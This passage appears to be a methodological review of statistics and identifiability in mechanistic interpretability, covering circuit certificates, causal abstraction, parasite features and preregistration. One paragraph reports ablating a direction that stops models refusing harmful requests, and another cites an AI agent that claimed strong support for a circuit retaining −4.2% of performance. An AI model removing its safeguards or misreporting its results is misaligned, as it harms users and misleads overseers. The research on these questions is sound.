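In Asiaee's tests, adaptive sampling, which learns from earlier failures, had a higher median number of interventions than ordinary sampling. To show that a network with about 55% agreement was below 70%, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 interventions and adaptive sampling needed 118. To show that a network with about 92% agreement was above 90%, they needed medians of 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high agreement. But ordinary sampling had the lower median in both tasks, each run with only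 five random seeds, and neither task counted how many distinct failures each method found.

### The minimum cost of a claim

A confidence sequence tells a researcher when to stop, but not how long that will take. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a lower limit. They define a certificate as a stopping rule that leads researchers to assert a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the network's mechanism. The cost depends on the information distance D* between the network's real mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

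D* = max over w of [min over false mechanisms of Σ w_a × KL_a]

KL_a is the KL divergence between the results that the real mechanism and the false one would give for intervention a, and w_a is the share of trials spent on that intervention. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the hardest alternative to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials as well as possible. Any certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

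log(1/α) / D*

interventions. If D* is zero, no number of them is enough.

Suppose the claim is that swapping in the activations of some pair of heads produces the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. D* then depends on the success rate of the best pair:

| True success rate of the best pair | D* | Minimum average number of interventions (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.0365 | 82 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
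| 90.5% | 0.00014 | about 21,200 |

Halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. If no single head is enough, the circuit size is two in all three rows, so the claim that it is below three always holds by the same margin. That margin doesn't predict how many interventions are needed, because the size stays at two until the best pair falls below 90%.

He and colleagues found the same problem with integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. To compute it, one finds the cut through a network that does the least damage per severed connection, then reports the total damage from that cut. A tiny change in the network can change which cut is selected and make the reported value jump. In one example, the value stayed at least 0.389 bits above the claimed threshold of 0.5 while the network's distance from such a jump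 shrank 64-fold. D* falls with the square of that distance, so the minimum number of interventions rose about 4,000-fold.

### Estimates near the threshold

Researchers often skip the certificate and just check whether a circuit's average score passes the threshold. He and colleagues tested this shortcut on GPT-2 small and five similar models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported them 16% of the time. Sampling error alone is enough to cause this, because a set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 of 100 prompts about 39% of the time.

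In 3,600 audits, their certificate never supported such a claim. It computes an e-value for each candidate set of heads and averages them. The average is also an e-value, so the researcher can assert that at least one set works once the average reaches 20. If only one of 470 candidates works, its e-value has to reach about 9,400. Because e-values grow exponentially with the number of interventions, this higher threshold only raises the minimum number of interventions on that set from 82 to about 250, for a success rate of 97%.

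### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. For each combination of model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. They then registered their claims, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need before running new interventions on new prompts.

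Of the 223 claims audited, 220 were certified, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the registered 80% prediction interval for 89% of the certified claims. Each certified claim had an e-value of at least 20. One more registered claim would have needed too many interventions to audit, which brings the total to 224. By the e-BH rule, the false discovery rate is therefore at most 224/(220 × 20), or 5.1%.

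This success rate does not mean that 99% of published circuit claims are true, because He and colleagues registered claims whose success rate in their pilot study was already at least 0.2 percentage points above the threshold. The searches and pilots took about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

Showing that a small set works requires only one example, but showing that no smaller set works requires testing every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. He et al. established an exact circuit size at the 90% threshold in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

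The same method worked for refusal. In each of five models, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing some direction prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests. This does not establish that it is the only direction with this effect or that removing it leaves other behaviour intact. A response counted as a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens.

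A certificate covers only the distribution and candidates that the researcher declared. The circuit audits used prompts built for particular tasks and exchanged attention heads only at the last token, so a set that passed might fail on ordinary text. If none of the proposed sets passes, an untested one might still work. The three uncertified claims may also be true, since an audit can run out of budget before it has enough evidence.

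## Do the data single out one explanation?

He and colleagues certified that a small set of attention heads is enough to produce an answer, but not that it is the only such set. A claim about *the* mechanism requires *identifiability*, meaning that the available evidence is compatible with only one explanation.

Suppose y = (a + b)x, and a researcher can observe only x and y. The data may show that a + b is 5, but a = 1 and b = 4 predict the same observations as a = 2 and b = 3. More observations would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help determine a. Some questions about neural networks likewise can't be answered by collecting more of the same data.

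### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting the nodes outside it to zero. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all output X, so they have zero error on every input. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0. Testing more inputs can't separate the other three, so a Bayesian who starts by giving each of them a probability of one-third will still do so after any number of tests.

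Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. It leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. It also discards {A, B}, which is the best description of this network, as becomes clear when the researcher sets each node separately:

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
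| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. Adding a test can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but cannot increase it. The useful interventions were obvious in this network, but a large network may have a backup pathway that operates only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

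### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, because A is 1 for the other input. The theory of *causal abstraction* uses these interventions to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then checks whether L and R agree. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on L or R has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

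Suppose the base input is two squares and two circles, so both pairs match and the answer is "yes". In a second input, the source, the left pair is a star and a moon, so L is "different". If the researcher copies that value of L into the base run, the algorithm answers "no". The researcher then copies the part of the network's activation that supposedly stores L from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also answers "no". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

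The part that stores L need not be a set of neurons. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm to sets of individual neurons, but they could match it after rotating the activations. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation:

1. Choose how many coordinates will represent L.
2. Rotate the activations from the base and source runs.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
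4. Undo the rotation and let the network continue.
5. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, so that the output moves towards the algorithm's answer, and repeat.

A high IIA on new inputs shows that the researcher can control the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

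### Patching through a dormant pathway

DAS searches for whatever direction makes the swaps work. In 2024 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued that the swaps can work for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, which involves two directions. One distinguishes the inputs, but later layers don't use it. The other can steer the output, but it is dormant, meaning ordinary inputs don't activate it. Patching along a direction between the two can turn a difference along the first into a change along the second, which then affects the output.

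For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both kinds, but raising it would make the network answer "yes". Swapping either number alone has no effect. Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction (1, 1), with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and the part of this along (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

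(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the network outputs "yes". The patch works even though neither kind of input changes that number in ordinary use.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, again including Geiger, replied that a real feature can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the two kinds of input instead produce (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers use only the second number. The direction (1, 1) still carries the information that the network uses, even though later layers ignore its first component.

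Swapping the second number alone distinguishes these two toy cases, because it changes the output in Wu's case but not in the dormant one. Such cases are harder to distinguish in a real network, because what has no effect on its nonlinear layers can vary from input to input.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the reply also argued that an explanation from DAS is still useful for predicting and manipulating the network. They consider the dispute resolved once researchers state what they want from an explanation. That is fair if the goal is to control the network. But the claim that the network normally uses the patched direction is false in the dormant case, however well the patch works.

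### Algorithms in random networks

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
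- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Each activation still identifies its input, so an activation that mixes coordinates from two inputs can identify both. The map can then act as a lookup table, converting each mixture into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

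Random networks fail the fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover them, but Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on them. Their flexible maps were neural networks that can be run backwards. On the task with two pairs of objects, the best of five runs reached an IIA of over 80% on a small random network, where guessing would give about 50%. In the trained network, rotations had a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored L and R. With flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where L and R were stored. One algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small to learn it.

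For language models, the test used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, though only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task during training. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

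### Should researchers restrict the maps?

Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. This is a good reason to prefer them, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. But the rotations' IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers faced the same problem when choosing how powerful a probe should be, and did not agree on an answer.

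New inputs provide another test. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the flexible map's IIA on the indirect-object task was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way the network handles names.

Geiger and colleagues base their defence mainly on generalisation. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, physical systems implement computations trivially. They accept the unrestricted definition as a minimal one, since even a strange map gives a researcher control over the network, but they argue that a true claim of implementation is not always a good explanation.

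Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by computing L and R, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect success with arrows. Linear maps may be a sensible restriction for some networks, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

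*Parasite Features* proves that even an invertible linear map can make a network appear to implement a feature. This is possible if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the network never connects the two. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. Unlike Makelov's dormant direction, the direction that controls the output may be active in ordinary use.

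In one experiment, researchers invented a grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But Pythia-1B has information about the subject's gender and a way to control the verb's number, and a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could connect the two. Swapping the resulting "feature" between sentences shifted the model towards the verb the rule required.

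The second experiment looked for a more plausible feature, carrying the one in two-digit addition. If Llama-3.1-8B is adding 27 and 64, and the researcher swaps in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a feature, but the slightly more flexible map could, using two dimensions of the activation. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated for the deletion, but the model probably did not rely on this feature.

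The researchers also moved activations around the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each point. For a real feature (the number of an ordinary subject), unpatched activations already lay in the region that produced their own output. For the two parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. This check distinguishes the two cases, which a high IIA alone cannot do.

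### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations can fit the same network, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it had perfect IIA. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 such alignments, with some for each algorithm.

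Part of the first total comes from forcing each neuron to have a yes-or-no meaning. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is the number of them that are 1. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. These labels are incompatible, but both are coarse descriptions of a neuron that counts. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because each passed every interchange intervention.

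As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The results may therefore not extend to language models, which learn a huge number of tasks. Still, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

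### Bias, length or the name of a group?

Alam found a similar ambiguity while re-examining the method for locating attention heads that carry social bias. The method scores heads on a model's fair and unfair responses to questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. In Qwen-2.5-7B, comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness, gave nearly the same pattern of scores with the sign reversed (a correlation of −0.950). The heads might therefore have been tracking length, since declining to choose a group takes more words than choosing one.

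To separate the two, Alam asked the same 60 questions with two new prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence. The prompts were meant to produce the long unfair responses and short fair ones that the original data lacked.

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
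| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

Across all the responses, the correlation with length was still −0.76, but this came largely from differences between the prompts. Within each prompt, the heads followed the fairness label more closely than they followed length, which was the opposite of what Alam had predicted.

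The experiment ruled out length as an explanation, but the heads may still be responding to a group's name rather than to bias. With the short-sentence prompt, all 47 unfair responses named one of the groups, and 12 of the 13 fair ones did not. This was partly inevitable, because the labelling rule counted a response as unfair only if it named a group. More responses of this kind would not separate the two explanations. Doing so would require fair responses that name the groups, unfair ones that don't, and a labelling rule that labels both correctly.

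### Breaking ties, or reporting them

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the choice of remedy depends on why several explanations fit the data equally well. Restricting the admissible explanations mainly helps with *underspecification*, in which many models fit the same observations, a common problem for probes. New interventions mainly help with *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behavior, as in the network with nodes A and B.

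A restriction is an assumption, so readers need to know about it. If a researcher considers only rotations and finds one good alignment, this shows that one rotation works, not that the network has only one way to represent the variable. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims should state such assumptions, for example that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating them. They report the same for a further 30, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are weak evidence of what the full papers contain.

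When several explanations remain tied, the researcher can report all of them. For the two-pathway network after ablation alone, that means reporting that either node is enough and the data fit both. A list of 910,000 interpretations would not be useful, but a researcher could report what they have in common, such as a neuron that appears in all of them.

### Realists and pragmatists

On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and interpretability research should find it. A tie between explanations then means that the evidence so far is too limited to pick out the right one. In the two-pathway network, we know what A and B do. Researchers can also keep adding tests, because they can read every weight in a network and set any activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours pragmatism but does not reject realism.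 It argues that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because their evidence has to single out the true algorithm.

Even perfect evidence might not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Two algorithms could be related in the same way, and a realist would then have to explain what makes one of them the real one.

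For a pragmatist, explanations are tools for prediction and control, so a tie does no harm if the surviving explanations serve a specific purpose equally well. Either {A} or {B} is enough to predict the two-pathway network's output. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off might conclude from {A} that removing A would be enough, when B would keep the output exactly the same.

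## How should a study be designed and reported?

When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers can at least state the assumptions that led them to prefer one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) tried to find out how often researchers do this.

### What papers report now

In their larger audit, two coders worked separately through 30 interpretability papers and judged, among other things, whether each paper treats a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. The coders agreed on 77% of the papers, and would have agreed on about 60% by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.77 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.43. The number of papers that use a score this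 way is 19 if every disagreement is resolved in the papers' favour and 26 if every one is resolved against them. A later re-coding matched the stricter labels even less well, with a κ of 0.25.

The coders saw little more than abstracts, so they were bound to find no paper with a section on its assumptions. Lin and Liu nevertheless call that finding robust. Their smaller audit is better evidence because its single coder searched the main texts. Six of its ten papers discussed some assumptions, but none had a section on them. Lin and Liu picked those ten papers by hand, and even a random sample of ten with no such sections would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

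Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify claims as overstated or not. They found that 53.5% were overstated, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63% after clustering by paper. The rate falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatement. It was 53% both inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement.

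Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reads a project's report and runs its code. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents. In one, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The most common inconsistency was a main result with no error bar, interval or test. The published failure rates imply that between 13 and 25 of the 30 projects had this fault. The count may be too high, because one failing run out of three was enough to fail a project on a check. If each run wrongly fails a sound project 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so 14% of the time.

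Nobody appears to have counted how often published interpretability papers report intervals, random seeds, baselines or corrections for multiple tests. The nearest figure comes from outside the field, in *The novelty exposed* (2026), which found that four of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs.

### Four proposals

Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions by number, explain how each could be tested or what would count against it, and describe how the conclusions change if it fails. For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. Economists already work this way.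 The rule takes little effort to follow, but authors could satisfy it with boilerplate or get around it by avoiding causal words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more analysis. In its workflow, researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, report the best explanation's remaining error, and check whether other explanations do equally well. They then estimate the uncertainty and compare the result with null models. Much of this takes little computation. For example, shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the network.

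Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* prescribes three steps in order. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on new networks. Next they intervene at several strengths, with controls. Finally they test whether the claim holds in a new setting without retuning. In a demonstration on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed thresholds set in advance. For the mechanism that survived, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. A procedure that can reject most of its candidates is informative, but few teams could train 300 large language models. For a single large model, researchers would have to test on new prompts and tasks instead of new networks, and the claim would then cover only that model.

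*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed attempts and criticisms too small for a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would link each claim to its evidence and warn people following the claim when one of its assumptions fails. The platform has no users yet, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, though Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would help.

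### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, measures and thresholds before they see the data. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, did this in version control, so readers can check the dates. It lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable, and never counts as a pass, if the instrument used to test it failed its own check. The study also named in advance the results that would count as refutations, and two of the seven applicable ones occurred. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) preregistered its main grid of interventions and labels the controls added during revision as post hoc.

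Choosing the criterion in advance matters most for borderline results. At one low steering strength, Jung and colleagues found that the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, while both Holm-corrected p-values were 0.0549. A team that had not committed to the corrected p-values beforehand could have reported the intervals and called the effect real. Registration can also specify how much effort goes into the baselines. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) points out that researchers tend to tune their own method more than the baselines, usually without meaning to.

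A preregistered test can still be a poor one. Mahale decided in advance to count circuit claims as unreliable if different settings led to different claims in more than 20% of pairs. The discovered circuits easily exceeded that threshold, but random circuits would have too, so the result revealed little.

Rubin (2025) objects that preregistration helps readers judge a test's severity only under some philosophies of science. Inflated error rates matter if a good test is one that rarely leads to a wrong conclusion, but not on Karl Popper's view, which judges a test by its relation to the theory. But a study that reports p-values relies on error rates, so the case for preregistration applies to it.

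### A complete design

Suppose a team suspects that a language model has a direction for "the model treats this statement as false". Because the claim is about the model's judgement, the team labels each statement with the verdict the model gives when asked, rather than with whether the statement is actually false. It averages over prompts that swap which letter means "false", so that the choice of letter doesn't affect the result.

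The team collects 250 facts on each of 12 topics and writes four statements per fact, such as "Lima is in Peru", "Lima is in Chile" and the negation of each. Two of the four statements are true and two are false, and "not" appears equally often in the true and false statements. The unit of analysis is the fact. The team uses six topics for training, two for choosing the layer and the steering strength, and four for testing, which gives 1,000 test facts. Four topics are too few to support a claim about topics in general, so the team reports the results for each one separately.

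The direction is the difference between the average activations for statements the model classifies as false and those it classifies as true, taken at the statement's last token. The team uses this vector and the same prompt for both probing and steering. That choice matters because *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions best at predicting truthfulness differed from those best at steering it. Its main experiments also used slightly different prompts for probing and steering, and its matched control changed both an instruction and a separator, so the control could not isolate the effect of either.

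On the training and validation topics the team may try anything, as long as it keeps a record. It then freezes the code and registers three claims:

| Claim | Comparisons that it must pass |
|---|---|
| Decoding: the direction predicts the verdict | Beats 99 shuffles of labels between whole facts, a classifier that reads only the text, and a probe on another model of similar size; also predicts the verdict on statements this model gets wrong |
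| Control: the direction changes the verdict | Beats 99 random, 99 main-subspace and 99 shuffled-label directions at the same dose |
| Specificity: the change concerns the statement | Leaves accuracy on unrelated questions within 3 points; makes the model correct the statement more often when editing a paragraph |

The statements that the model gets wrong can show whether a probe detects the truth or the model's verdict. If the probe is scored against the model's verdicts, a probe that detected truth would rank these statements backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5. If the model errs on 10% of the 4,000 test statements, there are 400 errors, but errors about the same fact are correlated. Even if they are equivalent to only 100 independent errors, half on true statements and half on false ones, the test has roughly 80% power to detect an AUROC of 0.65.

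The team uses the nine comparisons to test three claims (decoding, control and specificity, in that order), each at the 0.05 level. A claim passes only if all its comparisons do, and the team stops at the first claim that fails. This keeps the chance of reporting any false claim at 5% or less without a further correction, because the team can report one only by passing the test of the first false claim in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time.

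For the control claim, the team draws one statement per fact, adds the vector in one run and subtracts it in another, and measures the part of the effect that changes sign. The claim passes only if at most four of the 99 control directions in each family match or beat the vector, so that p is at most 5/100. Testing all 297 control directions takes about 600,000 short runs. As a positive control, the team also steers the model from English into French. If this steering fails, the control claim cannot be scored.

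The specificity claim sets the sample size. After each steered statement, the model answers an unrelated question, such as a sum. If steering changes whether a share q of the answers is right, but has no effect on average accuracy, an equivalence test with margin δ has 80% power at about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / δ²

With q = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, n is about 950, so 1,000 facts are enough. Detecting a rise in corrections from 20% to 30% takes about 290 paragraphs per condition. The team collects 300 with the vector and 300 with control directions, and people who don't know which condition each paragraph came from label all 600.

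The stopping rule is to run all 1,000 facts before looking at any test results. If an answer is still unclear, the team needs a new registered study on new facts. If the team had wanted to stop early, it could have planned a confidence sequence instead.

| Result | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|
| Decoding fails | There is no good evidence that this direction predicts the verdict; the intervals show what remains possible |
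| Decoding fails only on the model's errors | The direction may follow truth, or something that accompanies it, instead of the verdict |
| Decoding passes, control fails | The verdict is readable at this layer, but there is no good evidence that this direction controls it |
| Control fails only against shuffled labels | The push does more than an arbitrary one, but the study can't show that the effect depends on the labels |
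| Control passes, specificity fails | The vector changes verdicts, perhaps by disturbing the model or favouring the answer "false" |
| All three pass | On facts like these, this direction predicts and changes whether this model treats a statement as false |

Even the last result concerns only one direction in one trained model. It does not show that this is the only such direction, that another training run would produce it, or that it detects lies.

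A study that reports null results should also report the smallest effects it could reliably have detected. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from faulty tools, does this for each of its null controls. The smallest effects detectable with 80% power ranged from 17 to 23 percentage points, so the paper warns against reading its null results as evidence of no effect.

### How much testing is worthwhile?

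Few projects should begin with a design like this one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. If researchers call their results exploratory, requiring them to register every look at a network's activations would slow the search for ideas without protecting anyone. Confirmation can take few resources compared with the search that precedes it, as it did in the circuit audits by He and colleagues.

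If steering changes 95% of answers and random directions change 2%, a p-value adds almost nothing, because the size of the effect already rules out sampling error. It does not rule out other errors. Some of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, for example, were nearly perfect on one kind of question and failed on another. When an effect is very large, controlling for the most likely confound is more useful than computing a more precise interval.

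Collecting more data is another good alternative to elaborate statistics. Running a network on more prompts usually costs far less than recruiting more people for a psychology experiment, so a researcher with p = 0.03 can often do it. When a study has 80% power, about 74% of its significant p-values should be below 0.01 and 39% below 0.001. If most of a paper's p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, its experiments probably had low power or its results were reported selectively. However, more prompts will not fix a confound and will make a confounded result more significant. They also do not increase the number of training runs.

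The most serious challenge is the view that progress in interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by internal measures. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and colleagues. Such tasks can reveal failures that a probe's score does not. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors on medical cases even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

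Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but not on the real goal. Lan and colleagues add that researchers still have to define what it means to steer a model "well" and check whether the benchmark resembles actual use. Benchmarks also need null models, since sparse autoencoders with frozen random directions can match trained ones on some tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the benchmarks themselves, including how much their scores vary between random seeds.

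The claim determines how far a probe's usefulness can replace other tests. A team that only wants to flag statements the model will reject could skip the steering experiments and measure the probe's errors on the kind of text it will be used on. The team would need to repeat that measurement whenever the kind of text or the model changed, because it would not know why the probe worked.
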